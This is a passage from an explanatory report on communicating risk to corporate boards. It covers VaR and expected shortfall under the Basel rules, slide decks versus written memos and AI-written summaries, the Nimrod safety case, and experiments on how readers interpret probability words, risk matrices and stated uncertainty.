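Defenders of VaR have long said that it should be used alongside other tools. Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, made this case in a 1997 exchange with the trader Nassim Taleb, who thought it gave banks false confidence. Jorion accepted that the figure was imprecise but valued the discipline of collecting every position and thinking about risks in a structured way, with stress tests and judgment to cover what the model missed. Finextra similarly argues that VaR was only ever meant to be one tool among many.

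The best example in their favor is Goldman Sachs. *Risk Mismanagement*, Joe Nocera's 2009 article in the New York Times Magazine, describes how the bank's risk indicators, including VaR, began to look slightly wrong in December 2006. Its mortgage business had lost money ten days in a row. The chief financial officer called a meeting, about 15 people went through the bank's positions, and Goldman cut its exposure to mortgages before the crash. The chief financial officer emphasized the run of losses, so this is better evidence for looking at the figures every day than for VaR in particular.

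In March 2008, a group of bank supervisors compared 11 large firms and found that those that coped better had typically used a wide range of risk measures. That supports Jorion, though firms that are well run in other ways may also collect more measures. UBS had limits and stress tests alongside VaR, but they all failed together because they shared an assumption. Extra measures help most when they can be wrong for different reasons, and a simple cap on face value would have met that condition at UBS.

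Backtesting, the other usual safeguard, compares each day's VaR with what the bank gained or lost. Losses should exceed a sound 99% VaR on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. Under the Basel rules, a bank with five or more of these exceptions has to hold more capital. Risk.net's *UBS shrugs off VAR exceptions* reports that two quarters without exceptions spared UBS the penalties that the Swiss regulator imposes for poor models.

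However, a model would still pass the test about 44% of the time even if losses exceeded its VaR twice as often as they should. Backtesting is even less reliable at detecting the risk of rare disasters. A position that collapses on average one day in 500 has about a 61% chance of getting through a 250-day test without a collapse.

### Basel's change of measure

In the spring of 2008, UBS took its US mortgage positions out of its daily VaR. Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank as calling VaR "neither an adequate measure" of such illiquid positions nor a suitable way to control them. The bank was honest about VaR's limits, but removing the positions meant that its headline risk figure no longer covered the assets that had nearly ruined it.

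The Basel Committee proposed a broader change in May 2012, the month JPMorgan disclosed its losses. Banks that use their own models would calculate their trading capital from expected shortfall at 97.5% instead of VaR at 99%. The committee adopted the rule in 2016 and revised it in 2019. On a bell curve the two measures are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. They differ more when large losses are more common than the curve predicts. For example, a bond with a 0.5% chance of losing 100 has a 99% VaR of 0 but a 97.5% expected shortfall of 20.

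Twenty is still far below the possible loss of 100, because the average includes many cases with no loss. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion has an expected shortfall of $4 million. Directors who want to know what a catastrophe would cost need to see that figure separately.

Other parts of the rule may matter more for a bank like UBS. Banks must base the measure on a period of market stress and assume that the least liquid assets take up to 120 days to sell or hedge. UBS had assumed that it could sell a large portfolio of AAA-rated securities within a month. The committee also required banks to use a standard formula instead of their own models for securitized assets such as CDOs.

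Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR. To check a VaR, a supervisor only has to count the days on which losses exceeded it. To check an expected shortfall, the supervisor needs the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, and a year contains only about six of those. If a bank lost $10 million on each of five of them and $70 million on the sixth, the average would be $20 million with the sixth day and $10 million without it, so that one day could decide whether the model looked accurate.

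Expected shortfall also poses a theoretical problem. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that it is not "elicitable." A supervisor can score daily VaR forecasts against results so that the true figure earns the best score on average, but no such score exists for expected shortfall alone. Researchers later showed that one exists for the two measures together, and others devised direct tests, so expected shortfall can be tested. But the Basel rules still require banks to backtest VaR. A trading desk loses permission to use its own model if, within a year, its losses exceed its 99% VaR more than 12 times or its 97.5% VaR more than 30 times.

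As of 2026, only some countries apply the new rules, among them Canada, Japan and Switzerland, where UBS is based. The European Union has postponed its start twice, the second time to January 2027. The United Kingdom chose the same date for most of the rules and January 2028 for those on banks' own models. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and began redrafting it after banks objected. Even where the rules apply, a bank that uses the standard formula for everything does not have to calculate an expected shortfall.

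The capital rules also do not determine which number goes to the board, which the Basel Committee covers in separate principles on risk reporting. JPMorgan still calculates a one-day 95% VaR for its own managers. Risk.net's *JP Morgan's equity VAR hit GFC levels in March* reports that the figure for equities reached $138 million, its highest since early 2009. A director who saw that jump would have had good reason to ask what caused it. The bank attributed it to a client position that has since matured.

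## Comparing slide decks, written memos and machine-written summaries

Directors usually see a risk figure such as VaR in a slide deck, a written memo or an AI-drafted summary, with as much explanation as the writer had room for. Many executives have strong opinions about which format is best, but far fewer people have tested the formats, and most of those tests didn't measure decision quality.

### The argument against slides

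Tufte's criticism of the Boeing slide in the Columbia case was part of a broader attack on slides in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003). Tufte's first complaint is that slides hold too little. Many true statements are too long to fit on one, so people shorten them until they are no longer quite true. Tufte also counted the numbers in 217 charts from 28 books about PowerPoint. The median chart had 12, compared with 120 in the New York Times and more than 1,000 in the journal Science. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because textbook examples are deliberately simple. A bank's charts might be much denser.

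The second complaint is about nested bullet points. The Boeing slide used six levels of hierarchy to arrange 11 short sentences, while Richard Feynman's 600-page physics textbook used only two, chapters and headings. Readers tend to take a bullet's level as a sign of its importance, so a decisive fact at the lowest level looks like a detail. Tufte found that NASA's engineers wrote 90% of their several hundred e-mails about the possible danger to Columbia in ordinary sentences and paragraphs rather than bullet points.

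Tufte's most persuasive complaint is that bullets leave out the reasoning that connects the points. In an example from a 1998 Harvard Business Review article, a company's five-year plan lists three goals: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30% and introduce ten new products a year. New products might raise both market share and profits, or unexpected profits might pay for advertising and new products. These are different strategies, and a director who approves the list has not chosen between them.

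A slide in a risk briefing can list findings without explaining how they support the recommendation. Suppose a slide about an AI model reads "score below threshold," "safeguards tested" and "release recommended." The team may believe that the score alone justifies release, or it may doubt the score and be relying on the safeguards. If the safeguards later prove weak, the case for release still holds in the first situation but not in the second. The team could make its reasoning clear to the board by adding one sentence that explains why it recommends release.

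The usual defense of slide software is that careless authors and bad meeting habits produce bad slides, whatever the software. *Love Letters Tied to Bricks* (Lostumbo, 2024) provides some support for this from the US Department of Defense. Based on a review of research on presentations and informal interviews with officials, it concluded that the department's slides held too much information for an audience to absorb. Department policies made this worse by limiting the number of slides in a briefing and calling for slides that made sense without the presenter's remarks, so briefers crammed in everything they could.

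Tufte and Lostumbo both criticize slide decks that have to do the job of a report, though Tufte thinks the slides contain too little and Lostumbo thinks they contain too much. Both recommend a written report, but Tufte would use it instead of slides, while Lostumbo would keep it short, put the full analysis in it, and allow more slides with fewer words on each. If Lostumbo is right, the department could improve its briefings by dropping two rules, without changing its software. That is hard to reconcile with Tufte's claim that the software is inherently defective.

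### Amazon's six-page memos

Amazon is probably the best-known company to have banned slides. Business Insider's *A 2004 email from Jeff Bezos explains why Powerpoint presentations aren't allowed* reprints the founder's explanation to senior executives. Bezos argued that a four-page memo is harder to write than a 20-page deck because the writer has to work out what matters most and how things are related. He added that a list of bullet points typed in Word "would be just as bad as powerpoint." He shared Tufte's objection to bullets but did not blame the software for them.

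By 2018 the memos were six pages long. In that year's letter to shareholders, Amazon explained that everyone reads the memo silently at the start of the meeting, and acknowledged that the quality "varies widely." People who write the best memos redraft them, show them to colleagues, leave them for a couple of days and edit them again, which may take a week or more. Poor memos often come from writers who assumed a day or two would be enough.

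Busy people come to meetings without having read the papers, whether or not the meeting uses slides. Silent reading at the start solves this problem but takes time. A six-page memo might contain 3,000 words and take about 12 minutes to read, so a board with ten such memos on its agenda would read for two hours before discussing anything.

There is little evidence that the practice improves decisions. The letter compares Amazon's memos with one another but not with slides, and it mentions billions of dollars' worth of failures alongside the company's successes. In *Edward Tufte presentation method caused Jeff Bezos, Amazon, AWS to throw out PowerPoint*, Tufte (2022) cites a book by two former Amazon leaders who call the memos a miracle in communication. They know the practice well, but they are describing a method they liked at a company that was growing rich for many reasons. Amazon also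 combined prose, silent reading and long drafting, each of which could account for any benefit. Executives who read a carefully drafted deck in silence might do just as well.

The memo is also badly suited to emergencies. Thiokol's engineers had about three hours to prepare for the Challenger teleconference, and Boeing's had a few days to study the foam strike. Amazon estimates that a good six-page memo takes longer to write than either group had, although either could have written a clear paragraph.

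### What the experiments measured

People who choose to write memos may be more careful than people who choose slides, so a fair test has to assign the format at random. In *Does a presentation's medium affect its message*, Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017) randomly assigned 146 people to prepare a talk with PowerPoint, no visual aids, or Prezi, a program in which the presenter zooms around one large canvas. Presenters had 30 minutes to study a real company's situation and 45 minutes to prepare. They then spoke by video to small audiences playing the company's board, and tried to persuade them to let a retail chain sell the company's clothes.

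The 153 audience members rated PowerPoint talks and plain speech almost identically for effectiveness, at 2.63 and 2.66 out of 5. Prezi talks scored about 3.3. In a second experiment, 1,069 people each watched one recording online, either one of these talks or an unrelated video, and then decided whether to accept the chain's offer:

| What participants watched | Share who accepted the offer |
|---|---|
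| Prezi talk | 53.7% |
| PowerPoint talk | 49.8% |
| Talk without visual aids | 45.5% |
| Unrelated video | 37.5% |

The gap of about 4 points between PowerPoint and plain speech could easily be chance. With groups of this size, the result is consistent with slides doing anywhere from 4 points worse to 13 points better. Moulton and colleagues found no evidence that the format changed how well people remembered or understood the case.

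The experiment is less relevant to boards than its setting suggests. Nobody read a memo, so the results cannot help a company choose between slides and prose. The presenters were also trying to sell the offer, and the researchers counted acceptances rather than correct decisions. A board also has to reject bad proposals, and a format that made every proposal more attractive would make that harder.

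An earlier experiment by Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues, which Moulton and colleagues describe, comes closer to comparing slides with prose. Undergraduates judged the career prospects of a college football recruit from the same statistics. Some read a written summary, others saw printed slides with graphs, and others clicked through animated slides on a computer. Those who saw the animated slides tended to rate the player more highly, and there was some evidence that the effect was stronger among people who knew little about football.

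PolicyViz's *Research Reveals PowerPoint Is Not to Blame* (2019) puts the sample at 116 people and takes the result as a sign that slides can help persuade nonexperts. This is useful to presenters but a problem for a board of nonexperts, because every format contained the same statistics and should have led to the same judgments. The researchers tested only one animated presentation, though, so something specific to it may have impressed people.

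Slides also made both attorneys seem more persuasive, competent and credible to jurors in a mock trial that Moulton and colleagues describe, and jurors remembered more of what each attorney had said. The experiment used only two slide presentations. If the effect is real, a company should worry about meetings where the team that wants to proceed has a polished deck and the engineer who objects is on the phone without slides.

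Most other research comes from classrooms. A meta-analysis of 48 studies compared teaching with PowerPoint to traditional teaching and found an average difference of 0.067 standard deviations in favor of PowerPoint, with a 95% interval from −0.103 to 0.236. A difference that size would place the average student taught with slides ahead of about 53% of students taught without them, compared with 50% if slides made no difference. Moulton and colleagues counted 21 studies out of 26 in which students preferred slides to traditional teaching, but only 9 out of 28 in which students learned more with slides. An executive who asks directors whether they like the new board deck may therefore learn little about whether they understand it.

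These classroom studies also have serious flaws. Of the 66 studies of presentation software that Moulton and colleagues reviewed, none controlled for differences between presenters who chose different formats, and in 82% the researchers studied their own teaching or students. The studies usually compared the software with a blackboard or an overhead projector, which few companies would use to report a risk.

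The design of a slide may matter more than the choice to use one. *Assertion-evidence slides* have a full-sentence claim as the heading and visual evidence below it. *Assertion-evidence slides appear to lead to better comprehension and recall of more complex concepts* compared two audiences that heard the same recorded talk, one with slides of this kind and the other with slides that had topic headings and subtopics. The audience with full-sentence headings did better on complex material. Lostumbo also recommends putting the main point in the heading. But the heading of the misleading Boeing slide made a reassuring claim. A clear heading probably helps readers remember its message whether or not the evidence supports it.

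It is uncertain how much of this applies to directors. Unlike students, who listen to pass a test, directors can interrupt, ask for more evidence or postpone a decision. But directors reading about O-rings or AI evaluations are usually novices, like the students who knew little about football. Directors are also older than most participants, and in the first experiment by Moulton and colleagues, older audience members rated PowerPoint talks somewhat more highly.

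A better experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could give writers the same test results and hours, assign each one to produce a deck or a memo, and plant a serious weakness in the evidence, such as a model used far outside its tested range. They could then count how many experienced directors reading each format noticed the weakness and how many asked for more testing.

### The Nimrod safety case

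Long written documents do not always prevent these failures. On September 2, 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The aircraft had a long written safety case, but *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers.

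The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2005. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, which also quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the work into a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified." Some were both, including the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

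In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) explains how military safety cases had become hard to use. Consultants made them long, partly to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor." Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader could not pick out the few that mattered. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The long risk reports that AI companies now publish could develop the same faults.

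Slides were involved in this failure as well. Haddon-Cave recalls that officials signed off the supposedly finished safety case during a PowerPoint session. The inquiry recommended discouraging PowerPoint because it leads people to watch instead of think. But the safety case was defective before anyone summarized it. According to the inquiry, BAE's representatives also kept the number of open hazards from their customer, which no choice of format would have prevented. Officials could still have asked how many hazards remained open, whether they were given a document or slides.

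The inquiry wanted the armed forces to write shorter documents themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft were safe. Haddon-Cave also endorses advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, who advise writers to argue that "the risks are controlled," not that the system is safe, and to list where more work is needed. A decision-maker can then test the claims one hazard at a time instead of simply accepting a general claim of safety.

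Complex diagrams do not reliably fix the problems of long documents. Haddon-Cave describes charts of safety arguments that were yards long, and warns that their complexity can give false comfort. In an earlier rail accident inquiry, the judge Lord Cullen made the more practical suggestion that the main document should leave out the details but state the methods used and where readers can find the rest.

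### Summaries written by AI

Companies can now use AI models to shorten long documents. The best-known test of what gets lost is Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee's 2025 paper, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers, which came from leading science and medical journals.

They looked for claims that the summaries had broadened. A summary might turn a result about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general, change "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective," or turn a finding into a recommendation. The change of tense resembles the shift in the meaning of "below threshold" in the invented example of 6 successes in 40 trials.

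Most of the models overgeneralized. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalization, about 55% of the AI summaries would have.

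When asked to avoid inaccuracies, the models produced nearly twice as many overgeneralized conclusions as when simply asked for a summary. In the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, reminding people specifically to communicate reliability did help. A general request for accuracy does not specify which details to keep. A company would do better to ask for the number of trials, the interval, the conditions of the test and what the testers did not examine.

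The study did not measure what readers went on to believe or decide, and a broad statement is not always misleading. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so the percentages should not be applied to those in use in late 2026. But newer models in the study tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, which is a reason to test current models rather than assume they have improved.

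There is less evidence from the kind of documents boards read. In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator had staff and an AI model, Llama 2, summarize five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, then asked reviewers to score the summaries without knowing which were which. The human summaries earned 81% of the available points and the AI summaries 47%. Reviewers thought the AI summaries might create extra work because someone would have to check them against the originals. Llama 2 is long obsolete and the sample was tiny, but the blind comparison is easy to repeat.

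If Bezos was right that writing a memo forces people to think, a team that has AI write it may skip that thinking, even if AI summarizers improve. The Nimrod safety case had a similar weakness, because people with little experience of operating the aircraft produced the paperwork. Testers could partly avoid this problem by writing the main finding and its limits themselves, then using AI to search the full report for qualifications they had left out.

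A company can also test its AI summaries before relying on them. It could have AI summarize 20 old reports for which staff already know the most important caveat, then count how many summaries include that caveat. If even a few omitted it, directors would have good reason to ask for the original reports. Even if all 20 included it, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 14%.

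## Experiments on how readers interpret risk words, numbers and colors

When directors read in a deck, memo or AI summary that "a serious failure is unlikely," what they learn depends on what they think "unlikely" means. Psychologists have studied such words for more than half a century, mostly by asking members of the public to translate them into numbers. They have done less work on colors and risk matrices, and hardly any on executives.

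### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

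Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what probability they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This troubled Kent more than the State Department's misreading, because the Board had approved the sentence without agreeing on how likely the danger was. The same could happen when a committee approves the words "low risk" or an AI company rates a risk "very low."

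Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. They first tried 11 phrases but decided the distinctions were too fine for the evidence. The final five were "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. Some analysts pasted the scale on their walls. Others, whom Kent called the "poets," thought it gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up trying to make it official. Even Kent's essay is slightly inconsistent, because it lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" (30%), but a note beneath the scale translates "unlikely" as three to one against (25%).

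### The climate panel's definitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, publishes official definitions of its probability terms in a table in its reports. "Likely", for example, means a probability above 66%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the terms that way. They showed 223 people from a university community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel had intended. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

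| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than their official definitions, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. For "very likely", only 6% of those with the table gave a range that fit the definition, compared with 3% of those without it. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

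The results for the low terms may exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences that used them contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. Some participants may have misread the sentence rather than the term, which would help explain why people who could see "less than 10%" on the screen still gave a median answer of 17%.

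A larger study, with almost 11,000 responses across 24 countries and 17 languages, gave similar results. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of readers understood the terms as the panel intended when they saw only the words, and 40% did when the numbers were beside them. David Budescu, who led the study, told the three writers that some people may have let their own views about the climate affect their answers. Directors who already believe a product is safe might likewise let that belief affect how they interpret a risk estimate.

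Verma and colleagues also quote an IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, who saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that they understood, since people who misunderstand a word usually don't realize it.

Readers can also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and AI models express doubt, cites experiments in which readers assigned higher probabilities to a word when the event was common or its consequences were severe. "Unlikely" might therefore suggest a higher probability for a fatal explosion than for a late delivery. In *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the panel's definitions much more than British readers' did.

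*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review of 20 studies that found broad agreement between populations on the meaning of most of 52 expressions, with "possible" the main exception. But two populations can agree on average while their members disagree widely, so a chair can't tell from the average how any one of perhaps a dozen board members will read a word.

### When two steps are both "unlikely"

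Small disagreements about a word grow when a risk depends on several things going wrong. Suppose an AI company's report states that an attacker is unlikely to get past a model's safeguards, and that the monitoring system is unlikely to miss an attacker who does. One director takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 35%. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities:

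| "Unlikely" steps in a row | Director who reads 10% | Director who reads 35% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1% | About 12% | About 12 |
| 3 | 0.1% | About 4% | About 43 |

If the board would accept a 5% chance of a successful attack, the first director should vote for release and the second against it, even though both agree with everything in the report. If any attacker skilled enough to beat the safeguards could also evade the monitoring, the chance that both fail would stay at 10% or 35%.

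Few directors will do this multiplication if the report contains only words. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people given exact figures were more likely to calculate than those given words, who relied more on guesswork. People who calculated tended to be more accurate.

Words also change how people combine two opinions about the same event. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who hear two forecasts of 60% usually average them and stay near 60%, but people who hear "likely" twice tend to conclude that the event is very likely. That conclusion can be sensible if the two forecasters have separate evidence, but not if the second has only read the first one's report. A director should ask whether the evidence is separate, both for forecasts in words and for forecasts in numbers.

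In a laboratory experiment reported in *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found that people valued medium and high chances less when they were described in words than in numbers, even when participants translated the words into the right numbers. The researchers think that ambiguity itself put people off, and they advise managers to use numbers where possible.

### Reading a risk matrix

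Cox proved that any risk matrix must misrank some risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) used two randomized online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public to test whether people can use the information that a matrix does contain.

Their matrices had five likelihood bands, each covering probabilities five times as high as the one below. This logarithmic design fixes some of the mathematical faults, but readers have to notice that the steps are unequal. Cutting one flood's probability from 25% to 5% and another's from 1% to 0.2% both look like one step down the grid. The first cut is 20 percentage points and the second is 0.8, so the first is 25 times as valuable if the floods would do equal damage.

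Participants in the first experiment saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew toward the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Most could read off a risk's likelihood and impact, but participants overall did badly on 18 harder questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more. Average scores on these questions were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.8 for growing cells and 7.2 for text. Only participants who saw the growing cells scored significantly higher than those who saw text, and the benefit was small.

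In the second experiment, some participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw bands labeled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first group scored 7.6 on average and the second scored 10.4. Part of this gain was almost automatic, because one set of questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and participants could get the answer from the new labels. But the second group also did clearly better when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. The average participant in that group still got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

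The experiments mildly support using matrices to communicate risk, since readers did slightly better with matrices than with text when the researchers combined the easy and hard questions. But each matrix showed only one or two risks. A board might see 30 on a page, which could make a matrix more useful than a paragraph or harder to read.

Outside the laboratory, users of avalanche warnings also misread danger levels as evenly spaced. The European danger scale has five color-coded levels, and the experts who maintain it intend the danger to rise exponentially. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 320 users of Scottish forecasts how likely a person crossing a steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. The average answers were 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%, which rise in a nearly straight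 line. Only about 11% of respondents gave answers that rose by a larger amount at every level. A director who sees a rating go from 4 to 5 may think the risk has grown by a fifth or so when it has grown tenfold.

### Does a color boundary change choices?

In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from a Cambridge research center, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people in their studies were biased toward moves that changed a risk's color. This bias could lead a company to move one risk from red to yellow when reducing another would lower its expected losses more. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. Sutherland and Protopopescu advise against using color when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

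It does not give the size of the effect or the number of participants, so the result is a reason to be careful with color, but it does not show how much harm color does. Outside an experiment, a manager can also have good reason to prefer a color change. If company policy requires action on every red risk, turning one yellow removes that requirement, regardless of the effect on expected losses. In that case, the company should change both the policy and the chart.

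Colors may also mislead through their shade. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, presents evidence that people take darker areas of a map to be more dangerous. Using pale red for the worst category and dark green for the safest could therefore confuse readers. There is less reason to worry that red itself impairs judgment, because *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on color, found mixed or unclear results for its effect on risky choices.

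### Does admitting doubt reduce trust?

Engineers may leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower." They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

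| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two columns could easily be due to chance, but the verbal hedge clearly reduced trust in both the number and the writers. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The pattern was similar for immigration figures, regardless of people's views on immigration.

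In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%." Readers who saw the range thought the figure somewhat less certain, but they trusted the number and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

The comparison is slightly biased against words, because the hedge did not specify how much higher or lower the figure could be. Readers may have trusted the figure less because they recognized that they had less information. Lower trust in a number is also not always bad, since a director should rely less on a result from 40 trials than on one from 400.

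When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, participants did not find the number clearly more or less certain. They noticed the range but seemed to pay little attention to its width. In the invented AI test, directors might therefore react similarly to 7–29% and 12–19%, although only the first includes the 20% threshold. The writer needs to point that out. Participants who saw the word "estimated" found the number no less certain than those who saw no sign of uncertainty, so adding that word is not enough to convey uncertainty.

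A forecaster's credibility may also depend on whether the event occurs. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that for low-probability forecasts, using numbers helped credibility when the event occurred and hurt it when the event did not. Using numbers made no difference for high-probability forecasts. If the event does not occur, an engineer who correctly reported a 5% risk might therefore get slightly less credit than a colleague who called it "unlikely."

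### Professionals, executives and AI models

Almost all of these participants were members of the public, but professionals make similar mistakes. Intelligence analysts made them in Kent's time, and Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. Ebert and colleagues found that professional forecasters, like the public, did not read the avalanche scale as exponential. Both groups tended to overestimate the chance of triggering an avalanche and to underestimate how much it grows from one level to the next. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes but only 56% did so with logarithmic axes.

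Experts can also choose words that are too strong for their evidence. Facial examiners compare photographs and use set phrases to describe how strongly the images suggest that two faces belong to the same person. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* calculated the strength of the evidence from many examiners' answers to the same comparisons. In the median case, 75% of examiners chose a phrase that overstated the evidence.

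There seem to be no published experiments of this kind with executives or directors. The closest evidence is Kent's story about one senior official. Directors might do better than the public because many are used to working with figures, but the bias toward color changes was strongest among numerate people. Experience with matrices may not help much, although Sutherland and colleagues had too few experienced participants to be sure.

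AI models also translate probabilities when they summarize technical reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which models interpreted probability words broadly as people do, but their beliefs about a statement distorted their interpretation much more than people's beliefs do. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) also finds that models use these words differently from people. A company can avoid the problem by instructing the model to copy every probability from the original report as a number.

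### Formats that the evidence favors

The best-supported change is to put a number wherever a report now has a probability word. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and a combination in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers and the combination both did better than words alone on three measures of agreement. Using both should suit more readers than using numbers alone, because most people find words more natural.

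If a company keeps using risk words, it should define them as people ordinarily use them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes definitions based on American participants' answers. About 40% of British and Australian readings matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's official ones. Some of that gain probably comes from widening the extreme categories, which makes them easier to match. Budescu also recommends narrowing the range whenever the evidence allows, so that one risk might be "likely (65–75%)" and another "likely (60–85%)."

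The report also has to define the event. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers can disagree about what counts as "large" in a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents. Similarly, "A serious outage is unlikely" doesn't define "serious" or give a time period.

When comparing frequencies, writers should use the same denominator, as in 5 in 100 and 2 in 100, rather than 1 in 20 and 1 in 50. Pighin et al. (2023) found that people were less willing to take a gamble when the chance of losing was written as "1 in X", though the effect disappeared when the gamble was clearly the better choice. In a risk matrix with unequal steps, the labels should show how much each step multiplies the risk. The designer should use color only to mark a rule that the board has approved.

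Replacing words with numbers can make the implied advice less clear. Collins and Mandel found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the reverse. A director may read "unlikely" as advice not to worry, but "15%" contains no advice. The writer should therefore give the advice separately: "We estimate a 10–20% chance that this fault will stop customer payments for more than a day in the next 12 months. We recommend delaying the launch until we have fixed it."

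## Interview studies of what nonexperts believe about a hazard

A director can understand a figure such as 15% correctly and still misunderstand the danger, for example by thinking that a model that fails a test cannot do the task. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's beliefs about how a hazard arises and what anyone can do about it. In the early 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for finding out what readers believe before writing for them. They and others have mostly used it with the public, on subjects such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, but much of the method would also work with a board.

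### Starting from the reader's decision

Companies and agencies often write about risk by asking technical experts what to tell people, then circulating the draft internally for approval. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) object that the people approving it may know very little about what the readers believe or need. If the readers then miss the point, the writers may conclude that the readers are stupid.

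The alternative is to start from what readers have to decide. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes how Merz did this for an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck. Merz modeled the patient's choice and found that only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference to it. Fischhoff concludes that doctors should hide nothing, but that their first duty is to make sure patients understand those few.

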